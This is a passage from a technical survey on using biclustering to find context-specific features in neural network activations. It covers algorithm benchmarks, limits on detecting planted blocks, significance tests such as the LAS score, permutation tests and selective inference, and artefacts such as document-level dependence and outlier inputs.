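| MultiCluster | 0.17 | 15 seconds | 12 minutes |
| SDA | 0.17 | 46 seconds | 1.3 hours |
| nsNMF | 0.17 | 1.5 seconds | 4.4 minutes |
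| Plaid | 0.15 | 5 seconds | failed |

The paper's text gives 0.34 for SSLB instead of 0.37, which doesn't change the ranking. If the biclusters didn't overlap one another, an algorithm would score about 0.37 if each bicluster it found had the right size and shared 73% of its rows and 73% of its columns with a planted one. The other scores are much lower, even though most algorithms started with the true number of biclusters.

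The times are for runs with 20 to 25 factors, even on the largest matrix, which had 400 planted biclusters. With close to 400 factors, only nsNMF and MultiCluster finished within 12 hours. Accuracy generally fell as the matrices grew and as the number of biclusters rose. Extra noise made little difference except to Plaid.

Most algorithms recovered small biclusters less well than large ones, which is a bad sign for context-specific features, but Plaid and the nonnegative methods recovered some small biclusters perfectly. In the matrices with only small biclusters, each bicluster still covered 5% to 15% of the genes and 5% to 15% of the samples.

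The number of biclusters an algorithm returns is also a poor guide to the true number. In runs that started with 100 factors, the correlation between the two was 0.84 for a version of BicMix that first transforms each gene's values to a normal distribution, but −0.48 for SSLB, which tended to return fewer biclusters when there were more to find.

Nicholls and Wallace also used real data from mice with one of 106 genes disabled, where each disabled gene should produce a bicluster. Few algorithms grouped these mice well, because differences between tissues dominated the results. Two SSLB runs on the mouse data, differing only in their random seed, had an average clustering error of 0.28 when compared with each other.

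### Biclusters with few columns

In a more recent benchmark, *UnPaSt*, Hartung, Maier and colleagues (2024) compared 23 methods, including ordinary clustering and their own new algorithm. Their synthetic matrices had 200 samples, 10,000 genes (the columns) and four groups of patients. They varied the number of marker genes that distinguished each group, using 5, 50 or 500. They scored how well each method recovered the patients, but not the genes.

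Every method except UnPaSt did worse as the number of markers fell, and with five markers only a few methods found the groups. Ordinary clustering also did worse when groups overlapped and the data contained unrelated groups of correlated genes, while some biclustering methods were hardly affected.

For each gene separately, UnPaSt splits the samples into a high and a low group and computes a signal-to-noise ratio, |μ₁ − μ₂|/(σ₁ + σ₂), from the two groups' means and standard deviations. It keeps the gene only if the ratio is higher than splitting random normal values would usually give. It then clusters genes that split the samples in similar ways, and splits the samples again using each cluster. UnPaSt can therefore find a small set of markers among thousands of irrelevant genes, provided each marker separates the samples clearly.

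The real-data test most like a search for a context-specific feature was to find patients with a type of asthma defined by three marker genes, in data with about 18,000 genes. No ordinary clustering method found these patients better than chance. Only UnPaSt and QUBIC found them in both datasets. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, UnPaSt scored 0.87 in one dataset and 0.72 to 0.78 in the other, while QUBIC scored 0.40 and 0.71 respectively.

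These results come from UnPaSt's developers, who set its default parameters using the breast cancer data in the same study. The asthma data are a fairer test because they were not used for that tuning. In neural networks, UnPaSt seems promising for finding units that switch on in a particular context. It would miss the earlier code-and-prose example because neither unit's values differ between the two contexts.

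### A significant block can be invisible to singular vectors

Spectral methods look for biclusters in the leading singular vectors of the matrix. Sun and Nobel (2010), in *On the maximal size of Large-Average and ANOVA-fit Submatrices*, show why these vectors can miss a real block. They add a fixed constant to every cell of one block in a large matrix of independent standard normal noise. If the block's sides are much longer than log n but much shorter than √n, where n is the width of the matrix, the block is highly significant but leaves no trace in the top singular vectors.

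In a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix, noise alone produces a largest singular value of about 2√n = 200. Adding 1 to every cell of a 50 by 50 block adds a pattern with a singular value of only 50. By a standard result in random matrix theory, such a pattern appears in the leading singular vectors only if its singular value is above about √n = 100. Yet the block is far too large to have arisen by chance, since the largest block with an average of 1 in pure noise would be about 26 by 26.

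### Detecting a block and finding it

Scanning every 50 by 50 block would reveal the planted one, but there are about 10²⁷¹ of them. Faster tests need a stronger signal. The table gives rough estimates of how much one would have to add to each cell of the block, in standard deviations of the noise:

| Test | Signal needed |
|---|---|
| Best average among all 50 by 50 blocks | 0.7 |
| Largest singular value | 2 |
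| Largest single cell | 3 |
| Sum of the whole matrix | 12 |

The gap between the full scan and the fast tests may be unavoidable. Ma and Wu (2013), in *Computational barriers in minimax submatrix detection*, study a k by k block in a p by p matrix of normal noise. When k grows more slowly than p^(2/3) (about 464 for p = 10,000), every polynomial-time test needs a much stronger signal than the full scan, and the difference grows as a power of p. When k grows faster than p^(2/3), adding up all the entries does about as well as the full scan.

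Their proof relies on the planted clique conjecture. A clique is a set of points in a graph that are all linked to each other. The conjecture is that no polynomial-time algorithm can find a clique hidden in a random graph of n points if the clique has far fewer than √n points. Hirahara and Shimizu (2024), in *Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent*, prove that most versions of the conjecture are equivalent. *Universality of Computational Lower Bounds for Submatrix Detection* (2019) extends the computational limit to many kinds of noise that aren't normally distributed, which is useful because activations rarely are.

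Detecting a block is also easier than locating it. *Statistical Problems with Planted Structures* (Wu and Xu, 2018) separates detection from three levels of recovery: doing better than guessing, getting almost every member right, and getting every member right. For example, adding 0.05 to every cell in a 1,000 by 1,000 block of a symmetric 10,000 by 10,000 matrix of noise raises the sum of the matrix by 3.5 standard deviations. That is good evidence that something is there, but the sum doesn't show which rows and columns are involved.

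*Sharp Phase Transitions in Estimation with Low-Degree Polynomials* (2025) gives the weakest signal at which a known polynomial-time algorithm can locate the block:

λ = 1/(ρ√(en))

Here λ is the amount added to each cell, ρ is the share of rows in the block and e is about 2.718. In the example the formula gives 0.061, so a signal of 0.05 is easy to detect but too weak for any known fast algorithm to locate. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) adds evidence that, below this threshold, the time needed to locate the block must grow roughly exponentially with 1/λ². The evidence is for algorithms that compute polynomials of limited degree in the matrix entries. According to *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025), the limits for such algorithms match what the best known algorithms achieve on several problems of this kind, but this doesn't prove that no faster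 algorithm exists.

The sum test works only because every cell in the block moves in the same direction. In a multiplicative block with positive and negative values, the changes can cancel in the sum. *Efficient reductions from a Gaussian source with applications to statistical-computational tradeoffs* (2025) compares the two cases. For blocks with sides longer than √n, the signal needed for fast detection rises from about n/k² in the first case to about √n/k in the second, or from 0.01 to 0.1 in the example. Above that level, the fast methods that detect a multiplicative block can also find its rows and columns.

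### What this implies for activation matrices

None of these benchmarks used neural network activations, so what follows is inference. A matrix with a million inputs and 14,336 neurons has 14 billion entries, over 200 times as many as the largest matrix in Nicholls and Wallace's study. *CAdir* includes timing tests on up to 600,000 cells by 2,000 genes, but with only six clusters. Judging by the size of SAE dictionaries, a layer probably has thousands of features.

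Suppose a context occurs on 1,000 of the million inputs and involves 20 neurons. A block in an n by m matrix affects the leading singular vectors only if its own singular value is above about (nm)^(1/4), which is 346 here. The neurons would therefore have to shift by about 2.4 standard deviations within the context. A full scan could in principle detect a shift of about 0.9 standard deviations. Biclusters are harder to find in real activations because the background also contains other features, and broad ones, such as the difference between code and prose, will dominate the leading singular vectors.

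Many features may still be easy to find. A neuron that is active only in this context would have a standardised activation of about 32 there, far above any of these thresholds. Features are difficult to find when they cause small changes in neurons that are active for many other reasons. A search that finds nothing therefore does not show that a layer lacks context-specific features.

The search is much easier if either the units or the inputs are already known. Suppose the 20 neurons are known and each shifts by one standard deviation. If their noise is independent, their sum shifts by √20 ≈ 4.5 standard deviations. Keeping every input whose sum is above 3.5 standard deviations would retain about 83% of the right inputs and let in about 230 of the other 999,000. A graph of units, an SAE latent or a guess about the context could provide this starting point.

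Using ten times as many inputs would also lower the required shift, from 2.4 to 1.4 standard deviations, if the context stayed equally common. The gain is smaller when the extra tokens come from the same documents.

Before trusting any algorithm at this scale, it would be sensible to add blocks of known size and strength to the real activation matrix and see which ones the algorithm recovers. Software such as *G-bic* can generate fully synthetic test matrices, but these lack the real layer's other features.

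### Which method to try

The recommendations below combine the benchmark results with the inferences above. The sizes are those of the largest matrices on which the studies in this section ran each method. Inputs take the place of samples and units take the place of genes, except that the long dimension in Padilha and Campello's matrices was genes.

| Pattern | Method to try | Largest matrix tested | Main caution |
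|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks of high values with little overlap | LAS | 32,000 × 200 | Needs good starting points in a wide layer |
| Overlapping blocks of ones in a binarised matrix | BiBit or Bimax | 32,000 × 200 | Sensitive to noise and to the minimum size |
| Few units, each clearly on or off | UnPaSt | 1,079 × 196,310 | Misses units that only vary together |
| Additive blocks | SSLB, or Plaid for a small matrix | 6,000 × 10,000 for SSLB | Plaid failed on the largest matrix |
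| Multiplicative blocks with positive values | Take logarithms, then SSLB | 6,000 × 10,000 | Zeros need separate treatment |
| Multiplicative blocks with mixed signs | CPB | 32,000 × 200 | Works only with little noise and often returns small chance blocks |
| Many factors, when speed matters | nsNMF | 6,000 × 10,000 | Needs the number of factors and a cutoff for small weights |
| Large domains that do not overlap | Spectral biclustering (the checkerboard version) | 32,000 × 250 | Misses small blocks |
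| Rare contexts in a full layer | Graph of units, then an alternating search | None in these benchmarks | Plant test blocks first |

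## Testing a bicluster against chance

Suppose a search of 10,000 inputs by 4,096 units returns a bicluster of 50 inputs and 10 units, and its standardised activations average 0.91. If every cell held an independent value from a standard normal distribution, the probability that 500 cells chosen in advance would average at least that much would be below 10⁻⁹². Yet anyone can find such a block in pure noise by picking any ten units, adding up their values on each input, and keeping the 50 inputs with the largest sums. Those sums lie on average 2.89 standard deviations above the mean, which gives an average of 0.91 per cell.

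The figure of 10⁻⁹² is a p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if there is no real structure. It is correct only for a block chosen before seeing the data, but a search picks a block because it looks extreme. This matrix contains about 10¹⁶⁵ blocks of 50 by 10, so a tight pattern is weak evidence on its own. A proper test needs a null model, which describes what the matrix would look like without the structure sought, and must account for all the blocks the search could have returned.

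### The LAS score

The score that guides the LAS search includes this allowance explicitly. The null model of Shabalin and colleagues is an m by n matrix of independent standard normal values. The average of any one block of k rows and l columns has a standard deviation of 1/√(kl), so it is at least τ with probability Φ(−τ√(kl)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. There are C(m, k) × C(n, l) blocks of this size, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m.

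The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, a rule known as the union bound. The probability that some k by l block reaches τ is therefore at most the number of blocks times the probability for one. The score is the negative natural logarithm of that product:

S = −log[ C(m, k) × C(n, l) × Φ(−τ√(kl)) ]

A score of 3 means that noise would produce such a block at most 5% of the time, since e⁻³ is about 0.05. If the score is negative, the bound on that probability exceeds 1, so the score provides no evidence against chance.

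For a 50 by 10 block with an average of 1, τ√(kl) is 22.4 and the uncorrected p-value is about 5 × 10⁻¹¹¹. Its negative logarithm is 254, but the logarithm of the number of blocks is 380, so S = −126 and the block is not significant. If the average is 1.5, the first term rises to 567 and S is +187. The score changes sign at an average of 1.23. For other sizes in the same matrix, the formula gives these break-even averages:

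| Inputs × units | Cells | Average at which S = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 25 | 2.44 |
| 50 × 10 | 500 | 1.23 |
| 500 × 10 | 5,000 | 0.90 |
| 50 × 50 | 2,500 | 0.68 |
| 500 × 50 | 25,000 | 0.42 |

A 50 by 50 block needs a lower average than a 500 by 10 block, although it has half as many cells, because an extra input adds evidence only in proportion to the number of units in the block. Adding a 51st input to the 50 by 10 block raises the logarithm of the number of possible blocks by 5.3. If the new input's ten cells also average 1, they add only about 5 to the other term, so the score falls. Biclusters with very few units are therefore hard to distinguish from chance, however many inputs they cover, unless the units respond strongly.

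The formula corrects for the position of the block but not for its size, which LAS also chooses. This matrix has 41 million possible block sizes, so with a union bound over those as well, S must exceed about 20.5, not 3, to keep the chance of any false block under 5%. Shabalin and colleagues let the user choose the stopping threshold.

### How large a chance block can get

We can also fix the average and ask how large a block noise will produce. Sun and Nobel answer this for square blocks in an n by n matrix of standard normal noise. They find the size at which the expected number of blocks with an average of at least τ drops to about one. For large n, it is close to

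s = (4/τ²) × [ ln n − ln((4/τ²) ln n) + 1 ]

With n = 4,096 and τ = 1, this gives 23.25, so the largest block with an average of 1 expected by chance is about 23 by 23. The LAS score is consistent with this, at −11 for a 23 by 23 block in this matrix and +2.5 for a 24 by 24 block.

The limit grows slowly with the size of the matrix, from 23 for 4,096 rows and columns to only 43 for a million. It depends much more on τ. At τ = 2, the largest chance block in the smaller matrix is about 7 by 7. The limit is also sharp, because Sun and Nobel's bound on the probability of a larger block falls by a factor of roughly (n/ln n)² each time the block gains a row and a column. For n = 4,096, that factor is about 240,000.

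They also prove that, once n is large enough, the size of the largest chance block stays within a fixed distance of s. A union bound can be much too strict when the events overlap, as they do for blocks that share cells. This result shows that the correction is not much stricter than necessary, at least for square blocks in normal noise.

Blocks with more inputs than units can be larger than square ones. By the LAS score, noise in the 10,000 by 4,096 matrix could contain a block of about 120 inputs by 12 units with an average of 1. That block has 1,440 cells, compared with 529 in a 23 by 23 block. Additive blocks can be larger still, because adjusting each row and column separately makes them easier to fit. For n = 4,096, Sun and Nobel's formula gives an upper limit of roughly 150 by 150 for an additive block whose residual variance is half that of the noise, but they have no matching lower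 limit.

### Tests for other patterns

The LAS score applies only to blocks with a high average. The software toolbox *BSig* tests the significance of constant, additive, multiplicative, order-preserving and several other patterns. *TriSig* (Alexandre, Costa and Henriques, 2024) describes the method and extends it to three-dimensional data, such as patients by genes by time.

The calculation starts with p, the probability that a single row shows the pattern by chance. If the columns are independent, p is the product of the probabilities of the individual values. The number of rows with the pattern then follows a binomial distribution, and the p-value is the probability of seeing at least as many such rows as the bicluster has. If all columns have the same distribution, the pattern could equally have appeared in other columns, so the p-value is multiplied by the number of ways to choose that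 many columns.

In a binarised matrix of 10,000 inputs by 4,096 units, with each unit active on 3% of inputs, three independent units are all active on a given input with probability 0.03³ = 0.000027. We therefore expect 0.27 such inputs among the 10,000. If the three units were named in advance, three such inputs would give a p-value of 0.003. But there are 11 billion ways to choose three units, and after multiplying the p-value by that number, we need ten such inputs to bring it below 0.01.

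Order-preserving blocks need a similar calculation. *BicSPAM* (Henriques and Madeira, 2014) describes how OPSM, the original algorithm for such blocks, ranks candidates by an upper bound on the probability that a random matrix contains a block with more supporting rows. If five units are unrelated, one input in 120 has any given order of activations, or about 83 of 10,000. After correction for every ordered choice of five units from 4,096, a block needs about 180 inputs for its p-value to fall below 0.01.

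These tests depend heavily on the assumption that units are independent. If three units all respond to computer code, they will be active together far more often than the 0.27 times in 10,000 inputs expected under independence, and the test will find any block of them significant. Alexandre and colleagues let the user assume dependence instead and estimate the joint probability of the values from the data. This is less useful for an ordinary two-dimensional bicluster. If 100 of 10,000 inputs show the pattern, the estimated probability is 1% and the expected number is also 100, so no bicluster could be significant.

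Alexandre and colleagues show how much the choice of test can matter. They ran TRIAS, an exhaustive search algorithm, on three data sets and evaluated the patterns it found with their own test and two older ones. One older test compares a pattern's volume with the volume expected in uniformly distributed data. The other uses mutual information, which measures how much values depend on each other.

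| Data | TriSig | Volume test | Mutual information test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metabolites in urine | 100% significant | 100% | 0% |
| Gene expression in liver | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Penicillin fermentation, top 300 patterns | 22% | 100% | 60% |

In the full fermentation results, TriSig classified 91% of more than 3,400 patterns as spurious. The table shows that calling a bicluster significant means little unless the null model is also stated. It doesn't show which test is right, because nobody knows which of the patterns are real. None of these data sets comes from a neural network.

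### Shuffling the data

A permutation test estimates the p-value by experiment instead of by formula. The analyst shuffles the matrix to destroy the structure in question, runs the whole search again, records the best score, and repeats this many times. The p-value is (1 + b)/(1 + B), where B is the number of shuffles and b is the number whose best score was at least as high as the real matrix's. Because each shuffled matrix goes through the same search, the test accounts for the number of blocks and for the search failing to find the best one.

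The main drawback is running time. LAS took 85 minutes on the breast tumour data described earlier, so 99 shuffles would take nearly six days on the same machine and could not give a p-value below 0.01. The test also needs a score that allows fair comparison between blocks of different sizes. If the score were the plain average, tiny blocks would have the highest values in every shuffle, and a large real block could never score above them.

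Shuffles differ in what they leave intact, and this determines what a significant result means:

| Shuffle | What it keeps | What can still look significant without being a context-specific feature |
|---|---|---|
| Mix all the cells | Overall distribution of values | Units that are always on |
| Mix the values within each unit separately | Each unit's distribution | Inputs that activate many units at once |
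| Swap ones and zeros in a binarised matrix, keeping all row and column totals | How often each unit is active and how many units each input activates | Units that are related on every kind of input |
| Generate normal noise with the real means and covariances | Overall correlations between units | Patterns that arise because activations are not normal |

The tests in the top two rows of the table treat a unit with an activation near 20 on every input differently. Shuffling all the cells scatters the unit's high values across the matrix, so a block made of such units looks very unlikely to arise by chance. Shuffling within each unit changes almost nothing, so the same block appears in every shuffle and isn't counted as significant.

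The third shuffle is needed when some inputs activate many units. Suppose each unit is active on 5% of the inputs in one half of the data and 1% in the other half, with no other relationship between units. Ten given units will all be active together 83 times as often as independence predicts from their average rate of 3%. Shuffling within each unit removes the difference between the halves, so a chance block looks meaningful. The third shuffle instead swaps activations between two units on two inputs at a time. If, on those inputs, unit A is active only on input 1 and unit B only on input 2, the swap makes A active only on input 2 and B only on input 1. This preserves the number of active inputs for each unit and the number of active units for each input.

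The last method, a simulation rather than a shuffle, comes closest to testing whether a relationship holds only on some inputs. If two units have a correlation of 0.9 everywhere, they will have the same correlation in the simulated data, so a block containing them won't stand out. In the earlier code-and-prose example, the two units have no overall correlation, so the simulation makes them unrelated and the real blocks do stand out. Network activations are often far from normally distributed, so it would be sensible to also use a shuffle that keeps each unit's own distribution. All four methods treat inputs as interchangeable, but tokens from the same document are not.

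### Many overlapping biclusters

A search may return hundreds of biclusters, and an analyst may be willing to accept a few false ones. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false results among those accepted. To control it at a target rate q, Alexandre and colleagues recommend the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank i at which the p-value is no more than i × q/N, and accepts every bicluster up to that rank. With 1,000 biclusters and q = 5%, if exactly 200 have p-values of 0.01 or less, the procedure accepts at least those 200. Dividing 5% by the number of tests instead would require each p-value to be 0.00005 or less.

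The p-values must account for the search before they go into this procedure. If an algorithm returns the best 60 of 10¹⁶⁵ blocks, correcting for only 60 tests leaves almost all of the selection uncorrected.

Duplicates can make most of the distinct findings false even when the false share of the whole list stays below q. Suppose an algorithm returns 100 nearly identical versions of one real bicluster, all with tiny p-values, and 100 unrelated chance biclusters with p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. With q = 5%, the procedure accepts the 100 versions and, on average, between two and three of the chance biclusters. The false share is about 2.5%, within the 5% limit, but the list contains only one distinct real finding and two or three false ones. Merging the versions first lowers the threshold for the remaining 101 p-values to about 0.0005, which makes a false discovery unlikely.

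Merging matters because exhaustive algorithms such as Bimax produce many near-copies. Overlap also makes the p-values depend on each other, and the procedure's usual guarantee holds only under independence and some kinds of positive dependence. A stricter version works under any dependence by dividing q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N, where N is the number of biclusters. For 200 biclusters, the divisor is 5.9.

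### Testing a group on the data that formed it

After finding a bicluster, an analyst will often test whether its units are more active on its inputs than on the others. This is circular, because the search chose those inputs for their high activity on those units. The same mistake is easy to make with ordinary clusters. If an analyst draws 100 values from a standard normal distribution and splits them at the median, the upper half will average about 0.8 and the lower half about −0.8. The difference of 1.6 is eight times the standard error for two groups of 50 fixed in advance, which is 0.2, so a standard test gives a p-value near 10⁻¹⁵ even though the split created both clusters from a single population.

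In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (2020), Gao, Bien and Witten demonstrated the problem on 2,000 simulated data sets of pure noise. They divided each data set into three clusters and tested whether two of them had different means. The p-values were far too small, when they should have been spread evenly between 0 and 1. Biologists often make this mistake when they cluster cells by gene expression and then look for genes that differ between the clusters, and some widely used software does the same.

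Chen and Gao (2023), in *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering*, simulated two groups that differed in only two of ten correlated variables. After k-means clustering on all ten, standard tests gave p-values that were much too small, even for variables with no true difference. In a network, a unit could likewise look like a marker for a context only because the clustering used that unit, or others correlated with it, to assign inputs to that context.

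### New inputs

Clustering one part of the data and testing on the rest doesn't always make the test valid. Gao and colleagues clustered half of each noise data set, used a nearest-neighbour classifier to assign the other half to the clusters, and ran the test on that half only. The p-values were still far too small, because the classifier assigns a new point to the high cluster when its values are high, and the test then compares those same values between clusters.

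The equivalent mistake with a bicluster would be to keep its units, select the new inputs on which they are most active, and then report that they are active there. The test has to select the inputs in some other way or not select them at all.

One option is to count the new inputs on which all the bicluster's units are active together. The units are already fixed, so there is only one hypothesis to test. In the example with three units that are each active on 3% of inputs, the p-value is below 0.01 if all three are active together on at least three of 10,000 new inputs. When the units were chosen from the same data used for the test, ten such inputs were needed.

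For real-valued activations, we can select inputs using half the units and test the other half on those inputs. Suppose ten units each shift by one standard deviation on 50 of 10,000 new inputs, and their noise is independent. If we keep the 50 inputs with the highest sums over five of the units, only about 16 will be inputs where the units shift. The other five units will average 0.32 on the selected inputs, which is five standard errors above zero. New data can therefore confirm a 50 by 10 block with an average of 1, even though the same block has an LAS score of −126 in the data that produced it. Units that are correlated on every input would also pass this test, so the analyst should also check whether the relationship disappears on the other inputs.

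The analyst can also select the new inputs by their content. They read the bicluster's inputs, write a description such as "import statements in Python", and collect new texts that fit it without looking at any activations. This tests the description along with the bicluster, but a failure doesn't show which of the two was wrong.

New inputs for a network are easy to get, so there is little reason to skip this step unless the context is too rare to collect again. The new inputs should come from different documents.

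### Data thinning

Data thinning splits the value in every cell instead of splitting the set of inputs. If X is normal with a known variance and W is independent normal noise with mean zero and the same variance, then X + W and X − W are independent of each other and have the same mean as X. An analyst can search for biclusters in X + W and test them in X − W, using the same inputs and units in both, so there are no new inputs to assign to a group. But each copy has twice the variance of X, so a shift of one standard deviation becomes a shift of 0.71 standard deviations.

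The method requires knowing the variance and correlations of the noise. If X has a variance of 1 but the analyst adds noise with a variance of 0.5, the two copies have a correlation of 0.33, and the test is partly circular again. When the noise in different units is correlated, W must have the same correlations. Binarised entries can't be thinned.

Networks also normally have no measurement error to split, because the same input gives the same activations each time. Most of what a biclustering model treats as noise is the effect of other features. Even when thinning works, it shows only that the pattern is present on these inputs, and new inputs are needed to show that it recurs.

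### Selective inference

Selective inference uses all the data both to find a pattern and to test it, and corrects the p-value for the selection. To test two clusters, Gao and colleagues consider only the data sets in which the algorithm would have found the same two clusters, and calculate how often the difference between the cluster means would be at least as large as the observed one by chance. To do this, they move the clusters together or apart along the line between their means and find the distances at which the algorithm still returns the same clusters.

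In one of their examples, with two variables, the clusters are 4 units apart, and the algorithm finds them whenever the distance is at least 2.8. Suppose the distance between groups fixed in advance has a scale of 1, so that it exceeds d with probability exp(−d²/2). An ordinary test then gives a p-value of exp(−8), or 0.0003. Dividing this by the probability that the distance exceeds 2.8 gives a selective p-value of 0.017.

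*Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) extends the approach to k-means, and Chen and Gao extend it to testing one variable at a time, as is necessary when searching for marker units. These tests assume normally distributed data, and the exact results require a known variance or covariance. For hierarchical clustering, the calculation takes at least on the order of n² steps for n inputs, or 10¹² for a million inputs. To keep the problem manageable, the tests also condition on more than the clusters themselves, which can make real differences harder to detect.

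Lee, Sun and Taylor, in *Evaluating the statistical significance of biclusters*, do the same for blocks with a high average. Their p-value compares the winning block with its rivals. If the winner is k by k with sum S₁, each rival with sum S′ gives a cutoff of

S₁ − k² × (S₁ − S′) / (k² − number of shared cells)

and the highest cutoff counts. With noise of variance 1, the p-value is Φ(−S₁/k) divided by Φ(−cutoff/k). For a 10 by 10 block with a sum of 60, the possible results include these:

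| Rival that sets the cutoff | Cutoff | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of 50, no shared cells | 50 | 0.003 |
| Sum of 59.5, shares all but one row | 55 | 0.05 |
| Sum of 58, no shared cells | 58 | 0.30 |

When another block elsewhere in the matrix has nearly as large a sum, the best block looks like one of many chance blocks. Two equally strong real biclusters can therefore make each other look insignificant. A similar sum in a near-copy of the best block matters less, because replacing one row can't change the sum by much.

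The method also covers the LAS search, but the calculation then has to condition on every step from every random start. Lee and colleagues assume that the noise variance is known, and their theoretical results also assume that the block's size is known. Their simulations go up to 1,000 rows and columns. A significant result shows that the block contains some signal, but not that it has the right rows and columns. If a 10 by 10 block shares five rows and five columns with the true one, a quarter of its cells carry signal, and the test may well reject the null.

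Other tests apply to latent block models, which sort all rows and all columns into groups and treat the cells as independent once the groups are known. Watanabe and Suzuki (2020), in *Selective Inference for Latent Block Models*, test the group memberships that an algorithm has found. The exact test searches over all possible memberships, so they also offer an approximation based on simulated annealing, a randomised search method. *Goodness-of-fit Test for Latent Block Models* (2019) tests the number of groups, starting with one group of rows and one of columns and adding more until the model fits. With ten groups of rows and ten of columns, this takes up to 190 tests. The theory assumes that even the smallest block grows in proportion to the matrix, so it suits broad domains of text better than rare contexts. Latent block models also don't allow biclusters to overlap.

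### Marker latents in FeatureFinder

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes FeatureFinder, a tool in which these problems arise for a neural network. FeatureFinder looks for SAE latents that distinguish groups of prompts, mainly in Google's Gemma 2 models. It takes a matrix of prompts by latents, links each prompt to its 15 nearest neighbours, and divides the resulting graph into clusters with the Leiden algorithm. It then uses the Wilcoxon rank-sum test and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to find marker latents, which are more active in one group than in the rest.

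The rank-sum test doesn't require normally distributed data, but the groups it compares must be formed independently of the values being tested. According to the main description, the groups are the labels supplied with the prompts, such as their languages. Those labels exist before anyone looks at the activations, so the comparison is sound. According to an appendix, however, the tool identifies markers for each cluster, and the clusters come from the same latents that it then tests, which would make the test circular.

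The two descriptions lead to very different comparisons. In one experiment with 3,400 prompts in 17 languages, the default settings produced 271 clusters, or about 13 prompts per cluster. Agreement between the clusters and the languages was 0.024, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a larger experiment with 10,000 prompts in 20 languages, agreement was 0.315.

The paper reports that the markers that survived screening were much more active on prompts from their own category than on random controls, with p-values below 0.0001, but it doesn't say whether these prompts were separate from the ones used to form the clusters. The tool also has an optional permutation test, which uses 50 shuffles by default. With 50 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02, which is above the tool's threshold of 0.001 for markers.

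The statistical tests also pass many latents. For Romance languages they returned 2,453 candidates, which a language model filtered down to 18 based on specificity and relevance. The other candidates aren't necessarily false positives, since languages differ in many real ways. But the screening measures relevance, so it can't correct a circular p-value.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando did use new prompts in another experiment, on the neurons of a small transformer trained on Python code. For the top neuron in each of 14 syntax categories, a language model proposed a description and wrote new prompts, some that should activate the neuron and some that should not. The predictions were right 75% of the time on average, and more than 50% of the time for 12 of the 14 neurons. This avoids the circularity because the descriptions, not the activations, determined each prompt's group.

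The evidence for individual neurons is weaker. The reported accuracies are multiples of one sixteenth, so each neuron probably had about 16 test prompts. The neuron for class definitions scored 69%, or 11 out of 16, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in ten.

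## Artefacts that look like context-specific features

A bicluster can beat a null model and still be an artefact if the null model leaves out some ordinary property of the data. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) tested 141 hypotheses about the internal geometry of large networks trained on biological data. At least 15 showed a large effect that vanished under stricter null models. One of the largest effects was positive in all six subsets of the data but passed the strict test in only one.

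### Dependent rows

Tokens from the same document are not independent rows, and the usual correction for such grouped data is to compute an effective sample size. If a bicluster has n rows, m of them from each document, and two rows from the same document have a correlation of ρ, then

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose a bicluster's 5,000 rows come from 12 documents, and one of its units averages 0.1 standard deviations above its overall mean on those rows.

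| ρ | Effective rows | Standard errors above the mean | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 7.1 | 8 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 0.01 | 970 | 3.1 | 0.0009 |
| 0.1 | 117 | 1.1 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 0.5 | 0.31 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between tokens in the same document can eliminate evidence that looks overwhelming when the tokens are treated as independent. Taking more tokens from the same documents barely helps, because each document counts for at most 1/ρ independent rows, where ρ is the correlation. Here that limit is ten.

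Shuffling rows one at a time makes a permutation test too easy to pass when neighbouring rows are related. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks that solve physics equations, with activations recorded on a grid of points in space and time. Shuffling a concept's values across the grid destroyed their smoothness, so every concept in the study passed the test easily. For text, it is better to cut the corpus into excerpts of equal length and shuffle whole excerpts, separately for each unit. This breaks the links between units but keeps each unit's behaviour within an excerpt, including any effect of token position.

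A bicluster may be an artefact if its rows come mostly from a few documents. Counting the documents can miss this. If one document supplies 4,000 of 5,000 rows and 100 others supply ten each, the count is 101. A better measure is 1/Σp_d², where p_d is the share of rows from document d, which gives 1.6 in this example.

Copied text is an extreme case of dependence. Exact copies are easy to remove, but templates are harder to spot, such as the thousands of encyclopedia entries of the form "X is a village in Y district". Their rows have similar values on the units that respond to the template and different values on the units that respond to the names, which is the pattern a context-specific feature would produce. The analyst can replace names and numbers with placeholders and keep one row for each distinct passage. The model may well have a feature for village entries, but if this step reduces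 2,000 rows to 30, only those 30 should count as evidence for it.

### Popular units and popular inputs

A search that only counts joint activations favours units that are often active, so Shilov and colleagues compared each count with the number expected by chance. On 10,000 inputs, two unrelated units that are each active on 30% of inputs coincide about 900 times. Two unrelated units that are each active on 1% would coincide about once. If such a pair coincides 50 times, the two units are strongly linked, but the first pair's count is still 18 times as high. If the same few units appear in many biclusters, a likely reason is that they are often active, and the natural test is the swapping shuffle that keeps all row and column totals.

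*Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) compared an artificial network whose connections were copied from a nervous system with a randomly wired one. The network with copied connections seemed to do better early in training, but its advantage fell to almost nothing once both networks started from the same random weights and the random wiring kept each node's number of connections. Because this comparison needed both controls, it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from well-connected nodes.

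Inputs can also be popular, meaning that they rank among the highest activations for many features. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 164,246 questions from Quora through BERT, an early language model from Google. For each of the 768 coordinates of BERT's final layer, they listed the ten questions with the highest activations. The 7,680 places on these lists went to 4,551 different questions, whereas random selection would have given about 7,500. A single question about a rap lyric appeared in 56 of the lists, and the 1% of questions farthest from the rest took 48% of the places.

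A search for high averages could easily return a block of outlying inputs and the many units on which they have extreme values. Removing the most distant 1% of inputs and searching again would show whether this had happened.

### Coarse contexts

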